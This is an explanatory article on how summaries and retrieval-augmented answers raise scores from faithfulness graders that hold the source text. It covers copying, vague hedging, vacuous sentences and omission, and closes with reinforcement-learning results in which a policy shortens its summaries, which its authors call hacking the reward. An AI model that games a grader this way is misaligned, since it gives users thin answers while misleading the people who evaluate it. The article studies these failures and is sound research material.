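# How summaries and retrieval-augmented answers game faithfulness graders that hold the source document

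## How a grader that holds the source scores an answer

Automatic summarization turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main information. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. In both tasks, the output should be based on a specific text, the source, which is the document being summarized or the retrieved passages.

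Language models often add things that the source does not contain. A faithfulness grader is an automatic system that takes the source and the answer and scores how much of the answer the source supports. Researchers use these graders to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Having the source makes invented facts easier to catch, because the grader can check each claim against it. But the score is still not safe to maximize, because an answer can score perfectly by copying, leaving nearly everything out, stating the obvious, or using wording that the grader scores incorrectly. Researchers call this gaming the grader, and it can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

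An invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. The source is a short notice:

> The county closed the bridge on 3 May after inspectors found cracks in two of its nine piers. Repairs will cost £4 million. The county will pay half of that. The bridge is due to reopen in October.

The question is: why did the bridge close, and when will it reopen?

### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful (also called grounded) if it contains only what the source supports. It is factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose the October date in the notice is a misprint and the county plans to reopen the bridge in November. An answer that gives October is then faithful but false. If an answer adds that the bridge was built in 1931, it may well be true, but it is unfaithful because the notice doesn't include the year the bridge was built.

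In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues describe a model that summarized a BBC article about the London mayoral race and correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, although the article does not mention it. But when annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, they found that over 90% of the material from outside the article was erroneous. Maynez and colleagues still defended true additions, since a good human summarizer also draws on background knowledge.

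*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic consistency metrics, takes the stricter view that a text should be judged only against its source, regardless of the facts in the world. The reason is that judgments about real-world truth depend on what the judge knows and believes, while comparing two texts is a well-defined task. Most graders follow this stricter view, so their faithfulness scores don't protect against errors in the source.

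The terminology is inconsistent. *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, and much of the summarization literature calls metrics of faithfulness "factuality metrics". *RAG-TESTER* (2026), on testing retrieval-augmented systems, treats groundedness as another name for faithfulness and distinguishes it from completeness, which is whether the response includes the essential information the question needs. Much of the gaming involves answers that are faithful but incomplete.

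A source is usually said to support a sentence if it entails it, meaning that a reader of the source would conclude that the sentence is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test, in which a source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s". In the paper's main example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. It supports the sentence that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out his age from the dates. So support covers inference as well as matching words. In a harder example, a source lists the running times of three films, and the candidate sentence gives the total for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy. Whether the source supports that sentence depends on whether the reader may be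 assumed to know that these three films are the trilogy.

### What goes in and what comes out

Graders differ a lot inside, but a description of their inputs and outputs is enough to see how an answer can game them.

An entailment model takes the source as the premise and the answer (or one sentence of it) as the hypothesis, and returns a probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. It is trained on general-purpose pairs of short texts that people have labelled for entailment.

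A trained checker has the same inputs and outputs, but its training data are suited to this job. The standard example is *MiniCheck* (2024), which takes a document and a sentence and returns a score. A threshold, normally 0.5, converts the score into "supported" or "unsupported". GPT-4 wrote about 14,000 training examples with realistic errors for *MiniCheck*, and a version with 770 million parameters then matched GPT-4's accuracy on its benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost. The lower cost matters because a training run can need an enormous number of verdicts. *MiniCheck* also treats checking summaries and checking retrieval-augmented answers as the same problem, since both require comparing a statement with a document.

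Question-answering metrics measure agreement between the source and the answer. One component writes short questions from one of the two texts, another looks for the replies in the other text, and the metric compares the replies. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) compared a metric that draws its questions from the source with one that draws them from the summary, and found the source-based metric more robust across news and dialogue. Questions drawn from the source can also reveal omissions, which questions drawn from the summary miss because they concern only what the summary contains.

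Decompose-then-verify pipelines take the source and the answer and return a fraction. In *Ragas* (2023), a toolkit for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems, a language model first rewrites the answer as a list of separate statements and then returns a verdict on each. (How a grader splits a text, and how it combines the pieces, can move the score by itself.)

The last kind is the LLM judge, a general language model whose scores depend on its written instructions. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the judge receives the source and one summary sentence and must answer 0 or 1. It must answer 0 when in doubt, but count a phrase with no factual content, such as "In summary,", as faithful. *GroUSE* (2024), a benchmark for judges of grounded question answering, scores the whole answer more strictly. The answer gets 1 if every sentence cites a source and agrees with it, and 0 if any sentence fails.

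### The support share, and how it becomes a reward

Apart from all-or-nothing scales like that one, most faithfulness scores come down to the same simple number. Split the answer into n sentences or claims and let k be the number that the checker finds supported. The support share is k/n. *Ragas* computes it over statements. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, compute it over sentences. In symbols, the share for an answer y is

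$$R(y) = \frac{\left|\{\, i : g(y_i, P) \ge \kappa \,\}\right|}{n}$$

Here y_i is the i-th sentence of the answer, and P stands for the retrieved passages. The checker g estimates the probability that P supports each sentence. The numerator counts the sentences whose probability is at least the threshold κ.

The support share measures precision, the fraction of the answer's claims that the source supports. Recall is the fraction of the relevant facts in the source that the answer states correctly. Santillana (2026) points out in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* that a model can get a perfect precision score by stating one safe fact. A low recall score would reveal this, but measuring recall exactly requires a complete list of the relevant facts, and nobody has one for an ordinary article or a set of web pages. This is a large part of why graders report only precision.

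Reinforcement learning uses the grader's score as a training reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and the grader scores each one. An update to the model's parameters then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so. Over many questions, the policy shifts toward whatever kind of text scores well, and the procedure does not specify how the text should achieve its score.

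Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximizes the average of

$$R(y) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where β sets the price of drifting. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it carries no information about which direction is a good one. A drift toward careful sentences costs as much as an equally large drift toward copied ones.

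### Why support has cheap routes

The score k/n doesn't depend on the question or on what the answer leaves out. Given this, we can use the logic of support to predict what Pham and colleagues call shortcuts, which are changes in the answers that raise the score without making the model's own claims any more reliable.

Every text supports itself. If a notice contains the sentence "Repairs will cost £4 million", then the notice supports that sentence, and no competent checker should disagree. A sentence copied from the source is therefore almost guaranteed to score a point. This is how a grader should behave. Gabriel and colleagues expect a sound metric with a scale from 0 to 1 to give a document scored against itself about 1, so a checker that marked copied text as unsupported would fail a basic sanity test.

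Next, whatever supports a strong claim also supports every weaker one. If P entails s, and s entails w, then P entails w. Weakening a sentence is nearly mechanical. *HELP* (2019), a dataset for testing this kind of reasoning, lists the usual moves: replace a word with a more general one, drop a modifier, add an "or". "Some boys are happily dancing" entails "Some people are dancing". (Under a negation the direction flips, so the moves are not entirely blind.)

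Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, put the same point in terms of sets. For any output y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail y:

$$E(y) = \{y' : y' \Rightarrow y\}$$

An output is correct exactly when the reference answer is among the answers it allows. A vaguer output allows more answers, so it is correct in more circumstances. One example question asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the full answer is Sinking Spring Farm, in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The answer "Kentucky" is also correct, and would still be correct if he had been born on any other farm in the state.

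Developers deliberately train checkers to have this property. In the training data for *MiniCheck*, when a document supports a claim, every claim built from a subset of that claim's facts is also labeled "supported". A better-trained checker will therefore approve vague sentences more reliably, and rightly so. A claim weakened far enough needs no source at all. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question in place of the passages, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

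If k of an answer's n claims are supported, deleting an unsupported claim raises the supported share from k/n to k/(n − 1), as long as k is above zero. Adding a supported claim raises it to (k + 1)/(n + 1), as long as the answer contains an unsupported claim. So a writer can raise the score by removing an unsupported claim, or by keeping it and adding supported ones.

Deletion is often the right thing to do, but it becomes a problem when it continues after the errors are gone. Mohri and Hashimoto used it to improve factuality, judged against world knowledge rather than a supplied document. They removed the least certain claims from GPT-4's outputs until the rest reached a chosen level of correctness. On a test of long factual answers, the proportion of outputs with no errors rose from 30% to 80%, and most of the claims remained.

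For an empty answer, k/n becomes 0/0, so the score has to be set by convention. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that every text entails the empty output, which makes an empty output always correct. Gabriel and colleagues expect an empty summary to score about 0. *GroUSE* instructs the grader to give "null", neither a pass nor a fail, when an answer only asserts that no document responds to the question. In training, the convention determines whether refusing to answer is the best possible move or the worst.

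### Five answers about the bridge

The table scores five invented answers to the bridge question, one sentence at a time. For recall, the relevant facts are the two the question asks for, the cause (cracks in the piers) and the date (October).

| Answer | Text | Support share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words, one error | Inspectors found cracks in two of the piers. The county closed the bridge because of them. The other seven piers are sound. The bridge should open again in October. | 3/4 = 75% | 2/2 |
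| Copied | Repairs will cost £4 million. The county will pay half of that. | 2/2 = 100% | 0/2 |
| One fact | The bridge should open again in October. | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 |
| Hedged | The bridge closed over some kind of structural problem. It may reopen later in the year. | 2/2 = 100% | 0/2 |
| Vacuous | The bridge closed. It closed for a reason. | 2/2 = 100% | 0/2 |

The only answer that deals with both halves of the question comes last. (The hedged answer arguably deserves some credit for recall, depending on how much precision the person asking needs.)

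The checker correctly rejects the sentence that lowers the first answer's score by 25 points. The notice mentions cracks in two piers but says nothing about the other seven, which the inspectors may not have reached. Somebody deciding whether to walk under the bridge would want that sentence removed, and removing it raises the score to 3/3. But adding the two copied sentences about cost also raises the score, to 5/6 (83%), and leaves the error in place.

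Training can still push the model toward the useless answers, even though the repaired answer also scores 100%, because a sentence in the model's own words might fail the checker. Suppose such a sentence passes 90% of the time and a copied one always passes. An answer written entirely in the model's own words then has an expected score of 90%, and each sentence the model copies instead raises that score.

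When the score is the share of sentences that the source supports, a shorter answer can score higher because sentences differ in risk, and a policy can learn to drop the risky ones, which are often the specific ones that a reader wanted. If every sentence carried the same 10% risk of being unsupported, the expected score would be 90% for either one sentence or three. Under an all-or-nothing score, writing less helps even at equal risk. If the errors are independent, one sentence passes 90% of the time and three sentences all pass only about 73% of the time.

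### Right verdicts and wrong ones

The checker makes no mistakes in the bridge table. A careful person who had read the notice would agree with every verdict and still find four of the answers poor. In this kind of gaming, the grader correctly marks the text as supported by the source, but the text is of little use. A more accurate checker would not help, because the verdicts are already correct. The fix has to change what earns credit, for example by also measuring recall or by giving no credit for copied sentences.

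In the other kind of case, the grader misjudges whether the source supports the answer. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that appending a content-free sentence to a summary raised its score on several trained metrics. They also found that a GPT judge sometimes favoured a summary that fitted the judge's background knowledge over one that fitted the source. In the bridge case, a judge whose training data included news of a delay might accept "The bridge will reopen in November" even though the notice gives October. The careful person with the notice would overrule that verdict, and the obvious remedy is a better checker.

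Comparing the grader's verdicts with a careful reader's is the practical way to tell whether an answer exploits the scoring rule or the grader's mistakes, and filler can do either. Under the rule in *Averaging Bias*, "In summary," is faithful because it claims nothing, so an answer that gains points by adding such phrases gets correct verdicts on empty text. If the same phrase makes a checker pass a false claim next to it, the verdict on that claim is wrong, but a policy under training gets the same reward in both cases.

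## Summaries that score well because they copy

Copying is the oldest of these shortcuts, and for decades it was how summarizers worked. Extractive summarizers copy sentences from the document unchanged, while abstractive ones write their own. Abstractive summaries read better but contain far more errors.

*FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering metric for faithfulness, reported that errors became more frequent as a model's sentences moved away from the source's wording. It also treated extractive summarizers as largely faithful because they copy. This raised the question of whether the models behind the improved faithfulness scores of the time had learned to paraphrase correctly or only to paraphrase less.

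### Measuring how much a summary copies

Extractiveness is how much a summary reuses the source's wording. The usual measures come from *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries written by the publications' staff.

Both measures start by cutting the summary into fragments. A program reads the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also appears somewhere in the source. If it finds one, it marks the run as a fragment and jumps to the next word after it. Otherwise it marks the word as new and moves on by one. With |S| for the number of words in the summary and |f| for the number in a fragment, the measures are

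$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f| \qquad\qquad \text{Density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

Suppose a summary of the bridge notice is "Inspectors found cracks in two piers, so the county closed the bridge." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the program finds three copied fragments, "inspectors found cracks in two" (5 words), "piers" (1) and "the county closed the bridge" (5). Only "so" is new, so coverage is 11 of 12 words, or about 0.92. Density is (25 + 1 + 25)/12 = 4.25. It averages, over every word in the summary, the length of the copied fragment containing that word, so long copied runs raise it much more than scattered words do.

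Coverage alone can be misleading. "The county will pay £4 million" consists entirely of words from the notice, in two fragments, so its coverage is a perfect 1. It is also false, because the county pays only half. Its density is a modest 3.3. Copying the two sentences about the repair costs as they stand gives a single fragment of 12 words and a density of 12. (Density has no upper limit, and a longer copied passage scores higher, so comparisons work best between summaries of similar length.)

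### What the gains were made of

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Faithful or Extractive?* that three automatic faithfulness metrics all gave higher scores to models that copied more. They then asked how faithful an ordinary model would be if it copied as much as the supposedly improved ones.

They answered this with control models. They sorted the training examples by the coverage of the reference summaries, split them into quarters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART, a standard pre-trained text model, on each quarter. The training did not target faithfulness, and the four models differed in how much they copied because their training examples did. Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 outputs per model, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of "faithful" votes.

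Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the control models gives a trade-off curve. Ladhak and colleagues say a method has better *effective faithfulness* if it lies above this curve, meaning that it is more faithful than a control that copies just as much. Otherwise, training on more extractive examples would have improved faithfulness at least as much.

The table gives the results on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. The last column gives the distance, in points of faithfulness, from the curve formed by joining the four controls with straight lines.

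| Model | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Distance from curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, most abstractive quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 | – |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | – |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Control, most extractive quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 | – |
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2 | 86.3 | −1.2 |
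| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | +2.5 |

The earlier methods tested were Loss Truncation and DAE-based training. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, since these often contain unsupported material. DAE (dependency arc entailment) is a checker that assesses the grammatical links between words one at a time, and DAE-based training uses only the words that pass the check. Both methods were more faithful than ordinary BART, but they also copied more and fell slightly below the curve. On Wikihow, a dataset of how-to instructions, the DAE method was above the curve, but Loss Truncation was again below it.

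Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extraction. The Gigaword results support a slightly weaker conclusion. Ordinary BART sits well below the curve, and Loss Truncation scored 3.8 points higher than BART on faithfulness while copying only 3.4 points more. Along that stretch of the curve, that much extra copying raises faithfulness by about 0.6 points. So the method did fix something, but a plain model trained on more extractive examples fixed it too. With 200 headlines per model, gaps of about a point could also be due to chance.

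Their own fix is the selector. For each article, it scores the four controls' outputs with a checker fine-tuned on the human judgements and picks the most abstractive one that passes. It was above the curve on both datasets. Results were far better when the choice was based on the human judgements themselves, with faithfulness reaching 98% at a coverage of only 64%. For nearly every article, then, at least one of four ordinary models had written a faithful summary, often in fairly fresh wording, and the hard part is identifying it.

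### The same model, forced to paraphrase

Training four models confounds copying with whatever else differs between the quarters. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this by keeping the model fixed and changing how it generates text. (Their "factuality" is faithfulness to the input.) While the model writes, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for every copied fragment f:

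$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

With h = 4, a copied run of two words lowers the summary's probability by only 16%, a run of four halves it, and a run of eight cuts it to a sixteenth. The penalty therefore falls mainly on long copied runs. Lowering h makes the penalty harsher, and inverting the formula turns it into a reward for copying.

A score called MINT measured how much the summaries copied. It is 0% for pure copying and approaches 100% as the overlap with the source disappears. It combines the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences that come from the source with a measure of longer overlaps interrupted by small edits. Crowdworkers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each of 10,200 summaries, 600 for each of 17 combinations of model and setting.

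For a BART model trained on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with bullet-point summaries, the decline was steady:

| Setting | Abstractiveness (MINT, %) | Judged factual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying | 9.7 | 94.8 |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 |

So rewording lowers accuracy even when nothing else changes, but it explains only part of the difference between models. The same BART architecture trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, was factual 45.3% of the time, and a strong reward for copying raised that to only 53.7%. At 50% abstractiveness, the trend lines give 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model. The training data probably explains this gap, because almost 77% of XSum's reference summaries contain material that the articles don't support.

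A comparison on a third dataset, Multi-News, supports the same conclusion. One model was trained on the first 800 words of the source articles and another on only the first 500, with identical reference summaries. At equal abstractiveness, the second model's summaries were 4.5 points less factual. Its shorter input left out more of what the reference summaries mentioned, so it learned to make things up.

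The mild penalty cut the CNN/DailyMail model's density from 15.4 to 4.6 and its factuality by about four points, but hardly changed the overlap with the reference summaries. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to judge informativeness and coherence, and on this dataset the judges preferred the penalized summaries. Much of the copying did not help readers, but it would still have raised a faithfulness score.

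Dreyer and colleagues suggest reporting a weighted average, with factuality counting twice as much as abstractiveness. When humans judged factuality alone, a pointer-generator network, an older design with a built-in copying mechanism, scored highest of five models on CNN/DailyMail, at 92.5% against BART's 91.2%. The weighted average puts BART ahead, 66.4 to 63.5. The weight of two is a convention, but factuality would have to count almost nine times as much as abstractiveness before the older model won. A harder objection to answer is that the weighted average rewards fresh wording, which a legal or medical reader may not value at all.

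### Graders that mostly measure overlap

People in these studies also rated copied text as more faithful, and they were mostly right, but automatic graders gave it a larger advantage. In the comparison of five models, human judges scored the pointer-generator network 1.3 points above BART. FactCC, a widely used checker trained to classify sentences as consistent or inconsistent with a source, scored it almost 15 points above BART (90.7% against 75.9%).

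Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, treated density, which does not measure meaning, as if it were a faithfulness grader. Measured against human judgements of 16 summarization systems, density did as well as DAE and better than FactCC. FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.59) than with human ratings (0.36), and so did DAE's (0.76 and 0.38).

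The metrics become unreliable when the systems being compared all copy about equally little. Across all pairs of systems, density correctly identified the more faithful one 81% of the time, DAE 80% and FactCC 79%. When Durmus and colleagues looked only at systems that were both faithful and fairly abstractive, which included the best ones of the time, accuracy fell to 40%, 38% and 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

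To fix this, they trained a checker with a second component, which is trained to predict density from the checker's internal representation. The training pushes the representation to make that prediction fail, so the checker has to rely on other evidence. Accuracy rose to 85% over all pairs and 59% within the difficult group. A version of FactCC built on the same underlying model, without this step, reached only 28% in that group. The step helped, but 59% is still poor for choosing between systems.

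The overlap problem has persisted beyond these graders. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested faithfulness metrics on short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, and found that simple word overlap outperformed most trained metrics on this unfamiliar material.

Real checkers can also wrongly mark copied text down, so copying is reliable only with a checker that can handle the source. In *SinBrief* (2026), a study of Sinhala legal summaries, two baselines that only extract sentences got unexpectedly low scores from SummaC, an entailment-based metric. A version of the abstractive system scored 0.75, while the best extractive baseline scored 0.65. *SinBrief* attributes the low scores to a mismatch in the size of the text units that the metric compares.

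### Copied sentences that mislead

All of this work treats a copied sentence as faithful by default. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested this assumption in *Extractive is not Faithful*. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Four annotators with training in the field spent about three months checking the summaries, two annotators to each, and found at least one problem in 484 (30.3%).

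An extracted sentence can't contain a wrong name or an invented number. The problems come from what surrounds it, or no longer does:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected | Does the source still entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word like "he" or "that" now points to the wrong thing | 63 (3.9%) | No |
| Incomplete coreference | The word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 247 (15.4%) | Yes |
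| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or clause attaches to the wrong neighbour | 18 (1.1%) | No |
| Incomplete discourse | The neighbour it needs is missing | 171 (10.7%) | Yes |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a false impression | 79 (4.9%) | Yes |

"The county will pay half of that", copied from the bridge notice on its own, is a case of incomplete coreference because the reader can't tell what "that" refers to. Zhang and colleagues illustrate incorrect discourse with a summary of an article about rubbish on Mount Everest. The system extracted a clause saying that more than 200 climbers had died and put it directly before a fragment about cleaning up the trash. The climbers had died trying to reach the summit, but the summary reads as if the cleaning had killed them.

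A summary in the last category can mislead even when its grammar is intact. One article describes a steak-eating contest in Texas in which Molly Schuyler, a 124-pound woman, competed alone against teams of football players and wrestlers. She won easily, eating three 72-ounce steaks in 20 minutes. An extractive system called HeterGraph summarized the article by copying three of its sentences. The first introduces the hulking football players and wrestlers on one side, the second says that the contest wasn't even close, and the third gives the total as more than 13 pounds of steak. None of them mentions Schuyler, so a reader will conclude that the big men won and ate the 13 pounds.

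Existing graders detected almost no errors. FactCC gave 15 of the 16 systems an average of 0.90 or more out of 1, and DAE's average error was never above 0.02. HeterGraph averaged a perfect 1.00 on FactCC. FactCC's high scores follow from its training data, which used sentences from the source as examples of faithful text. Neither grader is designed to detect problems that arise between sentences. Their scores had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.05 with the number of problem types that the annotators found. BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, had the highest correlation of the existing metrics, at 0.37.

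Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, ExtEval, which checks for pronouns that have changed or lost their referents, linking words without their context, and a shift in sentiment between document and summary. It reached 0.54, but only 0.04 on misleading selection. The best measure of misleading selection was ExtEval's sentiment component, at 0.14, so none of the measures tested would have reliably caught the steak summary.

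Much of the 30% consists of cases like a dangling "he", which could fairly be called defects of style. At most 81 summaries, about 5%, make claims that the source doesn't entail. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that around 30% of abstractive summaries on the same dataset fail that test, so copying did remove most outright falsehoods. Most of the remaining problems are in text that a sentence-by-sentence checker is right to pass but that a careful reader of the whole summary would reject.

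The rate also depended heavily on how a system chose its sentences. Taking the first three sentences of the article gave the fewest problems, an average of 0.05 problem types per summary, because an article's opening is usually coherent. The system with the most problems, an average of 1.04 types, combined clauses to maximize an automatic score based on word overlap with the reference summary.

Selection can distort an abstractive summary just as easily. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing, or how emphasis and omission steer a reader's interpretation, across 27 summarization models. Summaries by language models often showed more framing than the human-written references, with elevated rates on science and public health. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain that omissions are hard to grade because the summary has no passage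 to inspect. Their method changes one fact in the source and measures whether the existing summary becomes less probable under a language model. If it doesn't, the summary probably didn't depend on that fact. They name the signal's sensitivity to wording as the main remaining problem.

### How much newer models copy

Large language models have mostly stopped copying long passages when simply asked for a summary. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) had nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, summarize CNN/DailyMail articles in three sentences. The summaries had an average coverage of 0.83 and an average density of 2.70, compared with 0.81 and 2.07 for human summaries of articles from the same dataset. The unconstrained BART model that Dreyer and colleagues studied had a density of 15.4. The test articles and instructions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap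 that large. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are a little old.

A grader could rank systems tolerably well by measuring overlap when they ranged from near-total copying to free paraphrase. But systems that all have a density between 2 and 3.5 are much closer to the group on which Durmus and colleagues saw accuracy fall below chance.

Copying can come back, however. Wang and colleagues also used the large models' summaries to train small BART models, which learned to favour the candidates that some automatic score ranked highest. The small models copied far more than their teachers. Ranking by ROUGE, a standard count of word overlap with a reference summary, gave a density of 16.3, while ranking by a language model's preferences gave 6.0. The articles and candidate summaries were the same in both cases, so the choice of score alone nearly tripled the density. (Reinforcement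 learning against a faithfulness grader is another way for copying to return.)

Some developers now deliberately bring copying back. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) raises the probability of any next word that would complete a word pair found in the source. In its human evaluation, this made summaries by three mid-sized models significantly more faithful without making them less readable. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that, among six models answering questions from supplied passages, those with higher copy coverage and density had fewer hallucinations. It then trains a model to prefer answers that copy heavily.

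Training a model to copy makes sense where a reader needs exact wording, as with a dosage or a contract clause, but it makes faithfulness scores harder to compare. A model trained to copy will score better than one that isn't, and unless coverage and density are reported with the score, readers can't tell whether the model has become any better at writing true sentences of its own.

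## An entailment reward for news summaries

A checker that ranks finished summaries can also be used to train a model to write them. When a team at Google tried this in 2023, the summaries became much more faithful with hardly any extra copying, and readers rated them more highly, though the model also learned to include less information. The models are small and old by current standards, but the team recorded how individual summaries changed during training, so we can see the shortcuts the model learned.

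Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, worked mainly with XSum, a BBC news dataset whose reference summaries often contain unsupported details. XSum's creators used each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so a name or number that appears only in the opening sentence has no support in the source. Models trained on these summaries learn to add unsupported details too, and Roit and colleagues wanted to stop this behavior through training, without collecting new summaries or human ratings.

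### How the reward works

They first fine-tuned T5, a Google text model, to imitate the XSum summaries. This supervised model was the starting point for reinforcement learning. The policy reads an article x and writes a summary y one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The n-th token earns the reward

$$r_n = (1-\alpha)\, r_n^{\text{NLI}} + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{SL}}(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)}$$

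NLI stands for natural language inference, the field's term for judging entailment. The NLI term is zero for every token except the marker that ends the summary, where it equals log p. Here p is the probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the article entails the whole summary. The classifier comes from *TRUE* and has 11 billion parameters, as many as the largest policy. It needs a complete summary to judge, so the reward comes only at the end. Because the reward is a single number for the whole summary, the training algorithm has to estimate which words raised or lowered it.

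Because the reward is logarithmic in p, raising p from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 points, while raising it from 50% to 99% adds only 0.7. The policy therefore gains most by avoiding summaries to which the classifier gives a very low p.

The other term is the KL penalty, written token by token. π_SL is the probability that the supervised model gives to the next token, and π_RL is the policy's own. If the policy gives a token a higher probability than the supervised model does, the ratio falls below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and α/(1 − α) corresponds to the coefficient β in the earlier formula. Roit and colleagues report one policy with a light penalty (α = 0.1) and one with a heavier penalty (α = 0.2). The two also differ in sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, so α alone doesn't explain the differences between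 them.

Adding up the rewards over a whole summary and solving for the best possible policy gives a standard result for rewards of this form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SL}}(y \mid x)\cdot p(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

So the ideal policy reweights the supervised model's possible summaries by a power of p. The power is 4 for α = 0.2 and 9 for α = 0.1. As an invented example, suppose the supervised model is 20 times as likely to write a specific summary as a vague one, and the classifier gives the specific one p = 0.6 and the vague one p = 0.95. At α = 0.2, the reweighting favours the vague summary by a factor of about 6, so the specific one remains more likely. At α = 0.1, the factor is about 62, so the vague summary becomes three times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum, but both settings push the model toward vagueness.

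The formula also suggests why copying might not increase the reward here. A long copied passage incurs a large penalty unless the supervised model would have copied it too, and on XSum that model rarely copied more than a word or two at a time. Padding with true sentences doesn't help either, because p applies to the summary as a whole, so they can't offset a false one. Dropping a doubtful detail or making it more general, however, raises p directly.

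### What readers thought of the summaries

The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The last four rows are human ratings of summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary.

| Measure | Supervised | Heavier penalty (α = 0.2) | Light penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward classifier (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
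| Q², a question-answering metric | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Average length (words) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Attribution: the article supports everything (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salience: captures the main idea (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Conciseness: only the necessary details (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Comprehensibility (%) | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 |

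In readers' ratings, training with the light penalty doubled attribution and raised salience by 16 points. The model outscored the BBC journalists' reference summaries that it had first learned to imitate, which scored only 23.6% on attribution and 62.6% on salience. Scores also improved on Q², which was not part of the reward. Simpler uses of the same classifier helped much less. When Roit and colleagues trained on the 60% of examples that the classifier accepted, attribution reached only 31.3%.

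Density shows little copying. Dividing it by coverage gives roughly the length of the run of copied text that contains an average copied word, and this rose from 1.1 words to 1.3. The policy used more of the article's vocabulary without lifting its sentences, as one would expect if it were inventing fewer names and numbers. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries, the same method raised entailment from 94.1% to 99.4% and barely changed the copying, with density going from 3.86 to 4.14.

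None of the four questions in the human evaluation covers whether the summary includes enough detail, though. A summary that leaves out a useful detail still gets full marks as long as it keeps the main idea, and it may even score higher on conciseness. With the light penalty, summaries became 18% shorter. The salience scores are good evidence that the shorter summaries kept the main point, but they don't measure whether readers would have wanted the missing details.

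### What the policy left out

Roit and colleagues found that summaries got shorter as the penalty got weaker. Their explanation is that the policy avoids inconsistencies by mentioning fewer details.

Roit and colleagues trained models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters at α = 0.2. Entailment rose for all three. The two larger models kept their summaries at nearly the same length, but the smallest ended up writing summaries half as long as the references. The researchers call this hacking the reward.

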